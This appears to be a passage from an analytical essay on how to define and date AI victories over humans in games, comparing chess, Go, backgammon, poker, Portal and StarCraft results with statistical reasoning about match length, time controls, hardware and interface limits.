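| X3D Fritz–Kasparov, November 2003 | 2–2 | 0 | 64% |
| Hydra–Adams, June 2005 | 5½–½ | +417 | 0.3% |
| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, November–December 2006 | 4–2 | +120 | 19% |

The three drawn matches count against the view that 1997 settled the matter. ChessBase's *Fritz Defends to Draw Game 8 and the Match!* (2002) reported that Deep Fritz had only half a point after three games of the 2002 match. A three-game match would therefore have been a clear human victory, but Deep Fritz took 3½ points from the remaining five games.

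Kasparov's match with Deep Junior ended in a draw that owed more to his nerves than to the position. He had a slight edge in the last game but offered a draw soon after sacrificing material for an attack, a decision that FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003) describes as strange. Memories of 1997 had weighed on him, and he explained afterwards that his one aim that day was "not to lose" (Lawrence Journal-World, *Man vs. Machine series ends 3-3*). A player protecting a level score may settle for less than the position offers, so a match result measures match tactics as well as strength.

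Hydra's win over Michael Adams is the only result in the table that a statistician would call decisive by itself. Adams, then seventh in the world, lost five of the six games and drew the other from what ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) described as an essentially lost position. The games were played at normal tournament speed. Princeton CITP's *Chess Computer Crushes Elite Human Player*, a blog post from the following week, concluded that it was "time to admit that computers play better chess than people". But Adams was not the champion, so the match does not count toward a forecast about beating the champion, even though it is the strongest evidence in the table.

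The reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost a match to Deep Fritz in Bonn at the end of 2006. The chess column *The Last Man* (2006) observed that he drew four of the first five games and would have drawn the other had he not overlooked a mate in one move. The column refused to excuse this oversight the way people had excused Kasparov's resignation in 1997. It argued that only humans make such mistakes, that the mistakes are inevitable, and that Fritz was never in real danger of losing a game. This seems right for a milestone about results, because a player who blunders under pressure is weaker in the sense that the Elo formula measures, however good their other moves are.

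Monty Newborn, a computer scientist who helped organise the match, thought it might end interest in developing chess computers further, according to Engadget's *Computer beats world chess champion, moving on to poker and go*. No reigning champion has played a comparable match against a leading program since.

If one game under tournament conditions is enough, machines reached the milestone in 1996. If the standard is one match, they reached it in 1997, and if it is a "majority of games", they reached it in 2004. The last date comes from Regan's table of human–computer events, which includes five matches with Kasparov, two with Kramnik, games with Viswanathan Anand and Adams, the Dortmund tournament of 2000 and two team contests in Bilbao. From February 1996 to the end of 2003, machines scored 19½ points from 41 games in these events, a little under half. The first Bilbao contest, in 2004,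 added 8½ from 12 and brought the total to 28 from 53.

By the end of 2006 the total was 45½ from 77, an implied lead of 64 rating points. That is almost the same as Deep Blue's 58, but with an interval of very roughly +10 to +120 instead of −140 to +310. The total combines a dozen programs over eleven years, so it can support a forecast about "computers" but not one about any single program. It also depends on the starting date. Counting from 1999, after Deep Blue had stopped playing, computers scored 14 points from 29 games up to the end of 2003 and 26 from the 36 games after that.

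The date of sustained superiority is the hardest to fix. Kramnik's 2006 loss is a natural choice, because he had held an earlier version of the same program to a draw and had four years to learn from it. One could also argue for 2005 based on Hydra's match, though the human team still scored two points out of four against Fritz in that year's Bilbao contest. Either way, the dates for the four readings span more than ten years. A forecaster who in 1990 gave a 70% chance that a computer would "beat the world champion" by the end of 2000 gets a Brier score of 0.09 under either of the first two readings and 0.49 under either of the last two.

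### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

In Go, the same readings give almost the same date. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history, in Seoul in March 2016. It won the first game on 9 March and had won the five-game match by 12 March. Lee won the fourth game the next day, and the final score was 4–1 to AlphaGo.

The scoring rules in AlphaGo's match against Lee made draws practically impossible, so only wins and losses need counting. If the two sides were equally strong, each of the 32 possible sequences of five results would be equally likely. A given side wins exactly four games in five of those sequences and all five games in one, so it would score 4–1 or better with probability 6/32, or 19%. AlphaGo's 4–1 win is therefore weak evidence that it was the stronger player, about as weak as Deep Fritz's 4–2 win over Kramnik. The score implies a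 lead of 241 Elo points, but at the usual 95% level it rules out only that AlphaGo was more than about 110 points weaker than Lee.

Few Go players were in that much doubt by then, because they were judging the moves. Before the match Lee had predicted a landslide in his own favour, and Schaeffer expected him to win. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records that strong doubts remained even after AlphaGo's second win. They ended with the third game, in which Lee attacked hard and the program held without apparent difficulty. The analysts An Younggil and David Ormerod declared AlphaGo "simply stronger than any known human Go player". A player has a one-in-eight chance of winning three straight games against an equal, so the score alone could not have justified that statement, though their reading of the games might have. Such readings can also miss something, as when Lee won the next day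 after a move at the centre of the board that the program answered badly.

Stronger evidence came within a year. Around New Year 2017, an improved version of AlphaGo, playing online as Master, won all 60 of its games against leading professionals, including the top-ranked Ke Jie. That record gives a 95% lower confidence bound of about 95% on its chance of winning a game, equivalent to a lead of more than 500 Elo points over these opponents. In May it beat Ke Jie 3–0 in a formal match.

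The online games are evidence about the Master version, not the program that had played Lee ten months earlier. They were also quick games, and at first the professionals didn't know what their opponent was. The online games therefore don't change the 4–1 result, but they make the argument over it unimportant for most forecasts. The match with Ke Jie came fourteen months after the first game against Lee, whereas chess programs first beat Kasparov almost eleven years before they beat Kramnik.

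The difference comes from how fast the machines were improving when they reached human level. A short match is most misleading while the two sides are within about 100 points of each other. A program that gains 20 points a year stays in that range for a decade, while one that gains 500 passes through it in months. Forecasters therefore need a strict definition of winning only if they expect slow progress.

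### Dice

Backgammon adds luck to the problem. In July 1979, in Monte Carlo, a program called BKG 9.8 beat the new world champion, Luigi Villa, by 7 points to 1. It was the first time a program had defeated a reigning world champion at any major board game. If one match is enough, the backgammon milestone was met that day, eighteen years before the one in chess. But the program's author, Hans Berliner, did not think it was the better player. When he went through the games afterwards, he found that Villa had made fewer mistakes but the program had had luckier rolls.

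How much can the dice do in a match to seven points? The First Internet Backgammon Server, where people have played since the early 1990s, rates players with a version of the Elo formula that takes the length of the match into account. The weaker player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*√*N*/2000))

where *D* is the rating gap and *N* the number of points needed to win. With a gap of 200 points the weaker player wins a seven-point match about 35% of the time, and a 25-point match about 24% of the time. Length helps only through its square root, so halving the influence of luck takes a match four times as long.

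The next serious challenger, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, played more games, but the result was no clearer. The program was developed at IBM and learned by playing against itself. Three versions played more than a hundred games in total against leading human players in 1991 and 1992. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reports that the last version lost a 40-game series to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point, and describes this as very close to parity.

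A match score is a less reliable guide to which player is better. A backgammon game can be worth one, two or three points, multiplied by the value of a doubling cube that players use to raise the stakes. The result of a single game has a standard deviation of roughly three points, and the total over 40 games has one of about 19. TD-Gammon's one-point loss to Robertie over 40 games is therefore consistent with its being anything from nearly a point per game worse than him to nearly a point per game better. An edge of a tenth of a point per game would already be useful, but establishing it from results alone would take about 3,500 games. If a single match decides the question, BKG counts as having beaten a world champion, while TD-Gammon, a far stronger program, doesn't count as having beaten even a former one.

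### Cards

Luck plays an even larger part in poker. For the big contests, researchers used two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a player can bet everything at any point. Players measure results in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Most hands end with one side winning a big blind or two, but a few involve hundreds, and in those the last card often decides who wins.

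If *σ* is the standard deviation of one hand and *m* the average margin per hand, then the number of hands needed before a 95% interval around the margin excludes zero is about

*n* = (1.96*σ*/*m*)²

In these contests, *σ* is plausibly 15 big blinds. A very good professional might win 5 big blinds per hundred hands from another, so *m* is 0.05 and *n* is about 346,000. Even for a huge edge of 15 per hundred, *n* is about 38,000. The chess figure of 66 games came from the same formula, with *σ* at 0.344 of a point and *m* at 0.083. The number of games needed depends on the ratio of *σ* to *m*, which was about four in Deep Blue's match and is commonly a hundred or more in poker.

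In April and May 2015, Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals at a casino in Pittsburgh. To reduce luck, the organisers dealt the same cards twice, giving one professional the hand that the program held against another. The humans finished 732,713 chips ahead, or 9.2 big blinds (of 100 chips each) per hundred hands.

The university called this a "statistical tie" because the margin fell short of significance at the 95% level. Many poker players thought the phrase absurd, since by their standards nine big blinds per hundred hands is a heavy defeat, and three of the four professionals had finished in profit. With *σ* at 15, the 95% interval for the human lead runs from about −1 to +20 big blinds per hundred hands, which barely includes zero. "Not significant" means that the data can't exclude a tie, but the best single estimate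 was still that the humans were much better.

The standard by which Claudico only tied is also far stricter than the one people apply to chess. If Claudico and the professionals had been equal, the humans would have had about a 4% chance of winning by as much as they did. If Deep Blue and Kasparov had been equal, Deep Blue would have had a 39% chance of achieving its 1997 result. Anyone who accepts that Deep Blue won should therefore accept that Claudico lost.

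In January 2017, Carnegie Mellon's new program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands against four professionals, two of whom had also played Claudico. Libratus won 1,766,250 chips, or 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands, and all four humans lost to it. The interval this time is about +6 to +23, and equally skilled players would produce such a margin in fewer than one in a thousand contests. Six hands, a sample the size of a chess match, would have shown nothing about who was better. This one match satisfied the first three readings of "beat" because the organisers had made it long enough, at twenty days, to outweigh the luck.

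### A date or a record

A single match has clear advantages as the basis for a forecast. It happens in public, on known days, under terms both sides accepted beforehand, and the human has every reason to try. The Computer History Museum's *Defeating the World Chess Champion* dates the first loss of a match by a world chess champion to a computer to 11 May 1997, and nobody disputes it. That clarity also allowed the Fredkin Prize committee to pay the Deep Blue team that summer. By contrast, nobody can name the day in 2004 or 2005 when chess programs became better than people.

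The 1997 date has also persisted. In another exhibition text, the Computer History Museum calls 1997 the "first and only time" that a computer defeated a world champion, which leaves out Kramnik's later loss. Anyone who used that text to resolve a forecast question would get the later match wrong. Journalists at the time were more guarded. The morning after Deep Blue's win, Weber (1997) wrote in *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* that it had unseated humanity "at least temporarily".

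A long record is better evidence of strength, but it is hard to get. Regan counts only a few hundred notable games between humans and computers under standard tournament conditions in forty years, and at most about a dozen for any major version of a program. The United States Chess Federation labels a rating provisional if it is based on 25 games or fewer, so every machine in this history was retired or changed before it had played enough games for a non-provisional rating. A longer record requires more human volunteers, and people lose interest once they expect to lose.

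Even an accurate win rate over many games can be a poor guide to how a program will do against a particular opponent. The intervals above assume that games are independent and that the program has the same chance of winning each one. OpenAI let the public play its Dota 2 program over four days in 2019. The program won 99.4% of the competitive games, but Canaan and colleagues note that one team beat it ten times in a row. If every game had carried the same independent 0.6% risk of defeat, ten straight losses would essentially never happen.

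One compromise was the Arimaa Challenge, which required a program to win matches against several human defenders. Another was the shogi researchers' 2015 declaration, which relied on expected results over many games. A simpler one is to keep the short match but require a wider margin, such as five points out of six. A machine equal to its opponent would score that well only 2% of the time, and the match would still provide a date. Hydra would have passed this test in 2005. Deep Blue and Deep Fritz would not have, so a question requiring that score against the reigning chess champion would still be open today, even though programs are hundreds of rating points stronger than any human, because no champion is willing to play them.

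## Thinking time and computing power

Garry Kasparov lost a match to a computer nearly three years before Deep Blue beat him. On 31 August 1994, in the first round of a knockout tournament in London, he lost by 1½ to ½ to Pentium Genius, a chess program running on a PC. *Intel Speed Chess Grand Prix. LONDON* (Crowther, 1994) reported the score within days. Hardly anyone gives 1994 as the year a computer beat the world champion, because each side had only 25 minutes per game. Deep Blue played at the slow pace of championship chess, with two hours for each player's first forty moves.

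A forecast that leaves out the time control therefore has several possible dates, and in chess the dates for fast games came first. In the late 1970s, the program Chess 4.7 had already beaten the master David Levy at blitz (about five minutes a side) but did not win their slow match.

### Kasparov's defeats at fast chess

In May 1994 the chip maker Intel staged a blitz tournament in Munich for 17 grandmasters and one PC, which ran a program called Fritz 3. According to ChessBase (2021), the company that sells Fritz, the program beat nine of the grandmasters, including Kasparov, and tied with him for first place. Its performance rating, the rating that would account for its score against those opponents, was above 2800. Kasparov then won the play-off by 4 to 1, as The Independent's *Chess* reported the following week. So at blitz a program had won a game against the champion but had lost a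 match to him. (Even the single game has an earlier date if casual play counts. In 1992 Kasparov played about 35 blitz games against a test version of Fritz on his laptop, and lost four.)

The London tournament allowed more time. Hartston (1994), in *I'd sooner play chess against a computer*, reports that Kasparov went straight from the draw to settle the rules with the chief arbiter, who allowed no extra time for passing moves to and from the computer. Any delay by the operator therefore counted against the machine's time. A delay of three seconds a move over 60 moves would use up three minutes, which is about an eighth of the time in a 25-minute game but more than half in a blitz game.

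Genius won the first game and drew the second, according to The Independent's *Summary*. Under the same coin-toss model, a machine as strong as Kasparov would do at least that well 31% of the time. Genius then beat Predrag Nikolić 2–0 and lost 0–2 to Viswanathan Anand, which gave it 3½ points from six games, the same score as Deep Blue in 1997. The Independent reported that the program ran about a third faster in a 1995 rematch in Cologne, but Kasparov won 1½–½, which left him and Genius level over the two matches.

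| Time for each side | A computer wins a game against Kasparov | A computer wins a match against Kasparov |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes for the game | May 1994 (1992 in casual play) | Not in 1994, when Fritz lost the play-off |
| 25 minutes for the game | 31 August 1994 | 31 August 1994 |
| 2 hours for the first 40 moves | 10 February 1996 | 11 May 1997 |

Suppose someone in 1990 gave a 20% chance that a computer would win a match against Kasparov by the end of 1995. The forecast's Brier score is 0.64 if the London match counts and 0.04 if it doesn't. That match was very short, at two games, but the forecaster would have had trouble explaining why two games are too few when six are enough.

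### What extra time buys

Chess programs of that period chose a move by trying each legal move, then each reply, and so on to some depth, and scoring the positions at the end. One move by one side is called a ply. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so a program that examined everything would need 30 to 40 times as much work to look one ply deeper. Programs skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice, which Regan explains reduces this factor to about six. Later shortcuts reduced it to below two.

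Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, played versions of it against each other at different search depths. Each extra ply added about 200 Elo points. If each ply takes six times as long as the one before, doubling the thinking time adds 1/log₂6, or 0.39, of a ply, which is about 77 points. A later experiment by Thompson and Joe Condon found that the gains shrank beyond a depth of seven. As with the shogi programs' ratings, games between programs may overstate the gain against people.

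Extra search depth did little for these programs when the danger lay far ahead. At a grandmaster tournament with slow time controls in Bad Godesberg, Alfred Kertesz, an international master rated only 2365, easily beat Fritz 3. One of the program's bishops was gradually running out of squares, but it would not lose anything for many moves, so it detected no threat and used its moves to guard a pawn. Doubling its thinking time would have extended its search by less than half a ply.

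A grandmaster sees such a danger almost at once, without working out the moves. But at blitz, people don't have time to check that the move they want to play doesn't lose a piece, which a program can check very well in a second. Giving both sides two hours removes most of the human's oversights, but the program still plays long plans about as poorly as before.

How much humans gain from more time is harder to measure. Some evidence comes from clock simultaneouses, in which a strong player faces several opponents at once with a normal clock running on every board. In 1966 Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, played one against a Warsaw team, with about an eighth of his opponents' time per move. His performance rating was 2441, which is 322 points below a later estimate of his strength. An eighth is three halvings, so he lost about 107 points per halving. That is more than the 77 points for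 Belle, but it's only one event, and some of the loss must come from switching between boards.

Fritz 3 allows a more direct comparison, because it played at both speeds on the same type of processor. At Bad Godesberg it scored 5½ out of 11, a performance rating of 2452, compared with more than 2800 in the Munich blitz. Each figure could be off by well over 100 points in either direction, but that is not enough to close a gap of about 350. A gap of that size lowers the expected score against an opponent rated 2800 from 50% to 12%. Preparation explains part of the gap, because several of the weaker players at Bad Godesberg had practised against their own copies of the program. Against the four grandmasters, most of whom had not, Fritz had a performance rating of 2652.

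If *h* is the number of rating points a person gains from each doubling of time and *m* the number a program gains, the program's lead over the person changes with thinking time *t* roughly as

lead(*t*) = lead(*t*₀) − (*h* − *m*) log₂(*t*/*t*₀)

where *t*₀ is the time control at which one already knows the lead. Going from five minutes a game to two hours for forty moves is about a 24-fold increase for a forty-move game, or 4.6 doublings. The Tal and Belle figures make *h* − *m* about 30 points, so a program that is level with the champion at blitz would be nearly 140 points behind at slow chess. The Fritz figures make it about 75 points. These estimates are crude, but both say that the program should pass the champion at blitz first.

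The delay between the blitz and slow milestones depends on how fast programs improve. The usual comparison, from 1994 to 1997, understates the delay because it compares a PC in 1994 with special-purpose hardware in 1997. PC programs of the Fritz family tied for first with Kasparov at blitz in 1994, drew a slow match with Vladimir Kramnik in 2002 and beat him in 2006. Closing a 350-point gap over those eight to twelve years means improving by about 30 to 45 points a year.

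Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, extends the scale at the slow end. In the mid-2000s, around the time the machine Hydra decisively beat Michael Adams at tournament speed, the German correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel beat Hydra in games that lasted months. Correspondence players commonly consult chess programs, so the formula may not explain his wins. He could test long-term plans against an engine and let it catch his oversights. Anyone writing a question about correspondence chess has to specify whether the reference human may do this. If so, "computer beats human" means that a computer alone beats a human who also has one.

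### AlphaGo against Fan Hui

In Go the effect seemed to be the opposite. In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, who held the second-lowest of nine professional ranks. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* explains that they played two matches of five games each. In the morning games each player had one hour, followed by three periods of 30 seconds. A player who moves within 30 seconds keeps the period, and one who overruns loses it. The afternoon games had only the three periods, so both sides had to make nearly every move in under 30 seconds.

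AlphaGo won the slow match 5–0 and the fast one 3–2. DeepMind's paper treated the slow games as the formal match, and 5–0 became the famous score. In the online discussion *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui 2p, 19x19, no handi, 5-0*, one participant concluded that the program struggled when time was short. Novack objected that a machine isn't tied to the clock as people are, because more computing power has the same effect as slowing time down.

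The results themselves are weak evidence about speed. AlphaGo lost two games out of ten. If the time control made no difference, both losses would fall among the five fast games in 10 of the 45 possible pairs, or 22% of the time. Fan may have needed a few games to get used to his opponent, or AlphaGo may have gained more than he did from the extra hour. Both matches went to AlphaGo, so either time control gives October 2015 for the first win over a professional on the full board without a handicap. Only a stricter question, such as one requiring four wins out of five, would get different answers from the morning and the afternoon. (Nobody outside the project could have resolved any of these questions until 27 January 2016, when DeepMind announced the result.)

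### Hardware as extra time

A searching program illustrates Novack's point. If its processor becomes twice as fast, it can examine as many positions in one minute as it previously did in two. With one processor, speed substitutes for time almost exactly. Spreading a search over many processors wastes some of the work, and Regan notes that chess programs get less than the full benefit from extra cores. A time limit without a hardware limit therefore restricts how much the human can think but not how much the machine can compute.

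AlphaGo shows how much computing power can matter. According to DeepMind's figures, quoted in the same thread, the single-machine version used 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors. The distributed version, which spread its search over many machines, used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. The distributed version beat Fan Hui and won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, a lead of 400 log₁₀(0.77/0.23), or about 210 Elo points. It had 22 times as many graphics processors, or about 4.5 doublings, so the gain was about 47 points per doubling.

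On one machine, AlphaGo may have been only a slight favorite against Fan Hui. Its score of 8–2 over both matches implies a lead of 241 rating points. Subtracting the cluster's 210-point advantage leaves 31, which gives an expected score of about 0.54 per game and a 58% chance of winning a five-game match. This estimate is rough because it relies on only ten games, and the 210 points come from games between programs. Still, the first win over a professional may have depended on the cluster of machines, which a forecast about "a Go program" doesn't mention.

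AlphaGo beat Ke Jie at a summit in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. Okun, reporting from the summit, writes that according to DeepMind's David Silver, this version used a tenth of the computation of the one that had beaten Lee Sedol and ran on one machine with a single one of Google's specialised AI chips. Someone who had insisted on a single machine would therefore have waited at most fourteen months longer for a match win over one of the very best players.

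The strongest chess machines, such as Deep Thought and Deep Blue, generated and scored moves on purpose-built chips. In 1997 Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. AlphaGo examined about 60,000 a second in its search, so positions per second is of little use for comparing different types of program. An ordinary PC could already win a game against purpose-built hardware in 1995, when Fritz, running on a 90 MHz Pentium, beat a prototype of Deep Blue and took the title at the world computer championship in Hong Kong. ChessBase dates the event to 1996, but Regan's table lists it under 1995.

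One game is weak evidence of which was stronger. Regan's ratings, which are based on the quality of moves, give a better comparison. They put Deep Blue at 2850 in 1997, Deep Fritz on PC hardware at 3055 in 2002, and Pocket Fritz, a program on a phone, at 2905 in 2009. The error bars are between 140 and 190 points, so the three could be equal. Even so, a PC was playing at about Deep Blue's level within five years, and a phone was doing so within twelve.

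Most of that catching up cannot have come from raw speed. Regan cites an experiment in which a current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware fifty times faster. That speed advantage is 5.6 doublings, which would be worth about 265 points even at AlphaGo's rate of 47 points per doubling, but ten years of better software more than made up for it.

### Limits on hardware, cost or energy

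A milestone could limit the machine to the human's resources, such as the roughly 20 watts that a brain uses. If each of AlphaGo's 176 graphics processors drew 200 watts, they alone used about 35 kilowatts, or 1,760 times as much. That is 10.8 doublings. At 47 rating points per doubling, limiting AlphaGo to 20 watts would have lowered its rating by about 500 points. This extrapolates far beyond the range in which DeepMind measured the rate, but it suggests that a power limit would have kept the AlphaGo of 2015 well below Fan Hui's level.

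Without such a limit, a win may only show how much hardware a company was willing to use. A question writer who wants to know whether machines play more *efficiently* than people should include one. But energy use during the game leaves out the program's training and the person's years of study, so the writer has to say where the accounting starts. Judges would also need to measure the power supply, which organisers of chess matches never had to do, and a company may not want outsiders in its data centre.

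Cost is easier to check and closer to what most people care about, since a machine that is too expensive to run won't replace anybody. But it depends on details that have little to do with ability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the language model GPT-6 Astra on the same set of puzzle games. With the standard harness (the software that feeds a model the game and passes on its moves), it scored 62.7% for $26,000. With another harness, which preserved the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% for $19,000, so only the 99.9% result would have met a $20,000 limit.

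A forecast about what machines can do at all should set no limit, but it should require a record of the hardware so that readers can see what the win required. For a forecast about practical use, a limit in money is better than one in processors, because a processor from 1997 and one from 2026 are very different. The writer also needs to say whether the limit uses prices from the day the question opens or the day it resolves. As hardware gets cheaper, a limit based on prices at resolution becomes easier to meet each year even if the program doesn't improve.

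### A game that waits for the player

Chess clocks are designed for games in which players take turns. In a real-time video game, a slow player loses ground while thinking unless someone pauses the game. In September 2026, an enthusiast who posts as CozyBlaze paused the game while GPT-6 Astra was thinking, and the model played through all of *Portal*, a puzzle game in which the player moves through three-dimensional rooms by opening linked holes in the walls.

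Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes a modified pausing tool that held the game still while the model processed a screenshot and selected a sequence of inputs. The tool then resumed the game, carried out the inputs and paused it again. According to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, the model also received its character's exact position and viewing direction, and a single plan could contain up to 1,000 steps and cover about 99 seconds of play.

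During the run, the model made 3,336 tool calls to look at the game or act in it. At list prices the run would have cost $571.18, but CozyBlaze's $200 subscription covered it. The streams last nearly 24 hours but contain only about two hours of play, so the game was paused for about eleven seconds for every second it was moving. Each call took roughly 26 seconds on average, including only about two seconds of play, so the plans were usually far shorter than the maximum.

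The model finished in two hours on the game's own clock, while people playing *Portal* for the first time usually need around three. In real time, however, it took about eight times as long as they do. A forecast that "an AI will complete *Portal*" came true in September 2026, but this run did not fulfill one that required the AI to play at normal speed without pauses. CozyBlaze cautioned against treating the run as a benchmark.

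Game time is the more generous standard, and some question writers choose it deliberately. One Metaculus question allows a program the equivalent of 100 hours of real-time play to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, however long the computer takes. This standard suits questions about how much experience a program needs, but it is less suitable for questions about playing, because pausing gives the player thinking time that the game was designed to withhold. A person who pauses *Portal* still can't plan the next two seconds frame by frame and have a tool carry out the plan exactly. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games quickly, use such tools to construct runs, but rank those runs separately from live play.

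A third standard counts actions and ignores time. ARC Prize does this for ARC-AGI-3, whose games wait for the player, and reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In a game that waits, this is a fair test of how well a player plans. In *Portal*, counting only actions would hide the difference between a model that needs half a minute for each decision and a person who makes one while falling. Limits on actions per minute, which researchers have used in StarCraft, do not solve this problem because they restrict how often a program acts, not how long it may think first.

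In the strictest version, the game keeps running while the machine thinks. Hardware then matters again, as it does in blitz chess. When the game pauses for each decision, a faster processor only shortens the streams. Without the pauses, Astra would have had to make its decisions about eleven times faster to keep up its pace of play, or learn to think about the next move while carrying out the last one.

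## Reaction limits and what the machine is allowed to see

AlphaGo had a human assistant who entered its opponents' moves and placed its stones on the board. Canaan and colleagues point out that a camera and a robot arm would not have made it a better Go player or its matches fairer. A forecast about chess or Go can leave out the interface, which is how a player receives the state of the game and sends its moves, because both sides see the whole position and make one move at a time. A forecast about a real-time video game must specify it, because looking around and giving orders quickly are a large part of what people practise.

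StarCraft II is the best-documented case. Each player gathers resources, builds bases, trains an army and tries to destroy the opponent's base, all in real time. A human player sees one screen of a much larger map and has to move the camera to look elsewhere. Areas out of sight of the player's own units stay hidden. The player gives orders with a mouse and keyboard, and sometimes misses a click or hits the wrong key.

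### AlphaStar's eleven games

DeepMind's program AlphaStar first beat a professional on 12 December 2018, winning all five games against a player known as TLO. The game has three races, each with its own units and strategies, and TLO played as Protoss, which was not his usual choice. A week later AlphaStar won all five games against MaNa, a higher-ranked professional who specialises in Protoss. DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019. That day, MaNa beat a modified AlphaStar in a live game.

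The interface makes a bigger difference than requiring a professional to play his usual race, which moves the milestone by only a week. In the ten secret games, as Korzekwa (2019) explains in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, AlphaStar received a list of every unit and building on the map that the rules didn't hide from it, with the position, damage and available actions of each. It gave orders by unit and map coordinates, so it never had to aim a mouse. For the live game, DeepMind trained a version that had about one screen's worth of information at a time and had to spend actions on looking around, but it still didn't work from the picture on the screen.

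The camera may not be why AlphaStar lost, because the live version had also trained for only half as long as the ones that beat MaNa in December. It had about as much training as the versions that played TLO, and those lost 94% of their training games against the versions that beat MaNa. By the Elo formula, that is a gap of about 480 points, which could explain the defeat by itself. MaNa also found a flaw in how the program handled its units.

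Korzekwa suspected that the camera and the short training mattered most. The live version seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army, as one would expect of a player that can no longer watch two places at once. But one game played after both changes isn't enough to tell how much each one weakened its play.

DeepMind used a different version of its program in each of the eleven games, chosen from hundreds that had competed against one another, so the 10–1 record doesn't belong to a single program either. What MaNa learned about one opponent's habits might not apply to the next. A forecast that "a program" would beat a professional over several games was therefore still unresolved at the end of 2018, although a forecast that "AI" would do so had come true twice.

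### Why average speed misleads

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). DeepMind limited how quickly AlphaStar could react and how many actions it could take, and claimed that it played at about human speed. In its second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa 270, which seems to support this. Over each side's fastest five seconds, AlphaStar reached 495 and MaNa 615.

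Korzekwa looked at what the two sides were doing in those five seconds. MaNa's peaks came early in the game, when little was happening. He was switching back and forth between his workers and the building that produces them without giving either a new order, perhaps to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar peaked in the battle that probably decided the game. It moved its army into MaNa's base in a tight group, killed his most vulnerable units first and disabled others by lifting them off the ground, while giving a few orders in its own base.

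An average can't distinguish these two ways of using actions. In a hypothetical ten-minute game with one minute of fighting, a player who averages 180 APM makes 1,800 actions. If 500 of them come during the fight, the player makes about 144 a minute the rest of the time. An opponent who averages 270 APM but makes 300 actions in the fight makes about 267 a minute the rest of the time. The first player is a third slower on average but two-thirds faster during the fight, which decides the game.

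Raw counts also treat all actions as equally hard. Serral, then a top player, once made 100 actions in ten seconds, but many of them repeated a single command to turn a batch of creatures into soldiers. A player can do this by holding down a key, and with the right settings a keyboard can repeat a key 100 times a second, which counts as 6,000 APM. Korzekwa played one game normally, at 50 APM, and another full of pointless clicks and switches, at 130 APM, and did about equally well in both.

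To get a better comparison, he separated combat from everything else. He took 15 tournament replays of professionals whom other players considered exceptionally fast and measured their speed over five-second stretches. The table shows his results alongside AlphaStar's and the limit that DeepMind later imposed.

| | APM over five seconds | Actions in those five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals outside combat, frequent peaks | 550–600 | 46–50 |
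| Professionals in combat, typical peaks | 200–350 | 17–29 |
| Lowest combat peak of a professional who won | 215 | 18 |
| Lowest combat peak with which AlphaStar beat MaNa | just under 500 | about 41 |
| DeepMind's limit for AlphaStar in late 2019 | 264 | 22 |

AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions per minute for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, with perfect accuracy and no wasted commands. Korzekwa couldn't say with confidence that any human had exceeded 400 to 450 in combat once he discounted repeated clicks and orders to train new units. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match. Since he had looked for fast professionals, AlphaStar's advantage over an ordinary professional was probably larger.

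He still found the matter harder to settle than many of DeepMind's critics did. In their fastest stretches, the human players mixed fighting with routine tasks, and he had to tell the two apart by eye without being an expert on the game. His software also timed events wrong by a few seconds, which matters when the stretch he measured lasts only five seconds.

Better software would fix some of this, but counting actions can show only that AlphaStar was faster. It can't show whether AlphaStar would have lost at a lower speed, because good strategy can make up for slower actions to some unknown extent. Korzekwa thought that a version limited to human speed might be very difficult to build, or might need only a couple more weeks of training.

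### A slower AlphaStar

In the second half of 2019, DeepMind ran something close to the missing experiment by entering AlphaStar on the European ladder, the online system that ranks players and matches them with others of similar skill. Players could opt in to facing it, but it played anonymously, so they didn't know when they had met it. It had to view the game through a camera. DeepMind consulted professionals about its speed, and the final version could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, about half of what it had used in combat against MaNa. It reached Grandmaster, the rank for the top 200 players in each region.

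The anonymity also tested the limits, because inhuman speed would have revealed the program. Some players did recognise it, but mostly afterwards, when replays showed that it had never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts with which people select several units at once. Korzekwa knew of nobody who played at a high level without them, but a program that can address any unit directly doesn't need them. The new limits had brought AlphaStar's speed and field of view close to a human's, but it still gave orders to units directly, with no risk of a misplaced click.

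The limit of 22 actions in five seconds depends on what counts as an action. Replays from that summer by accounts that players believed were AlphaStar's show peaks of up to 380 APM, well above the 264 APM that the limit implies. DeepMind may have set a looser limit at first. The limit also covered only non-duplicate actions, whereas replay software counts repeats.

The restricted program seems to have been weaker. Its suspected accounts won 90 to 95% of their early ladder games, but the ladder begins with easier opponents. In September 2019, before the final version, Korzekwa estimated from incomplete records that the program was winning most of its games against Grandmasters, but that its rating would not have made it the favourite in a rematch with TLO, whom an earlier version had beaten 5–0 the previous December. This estimate is still the best evidence that the interface mattered, although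 the versions also differed in their training.

With no restrictions on the interface, AI first beat a professional at StarCraft II in December 2018. With a camera and a cap on actions, the firm result is that AI ranked among the top 200 players in a region in late 2019, which doesn't establish that it could beat the best of them.

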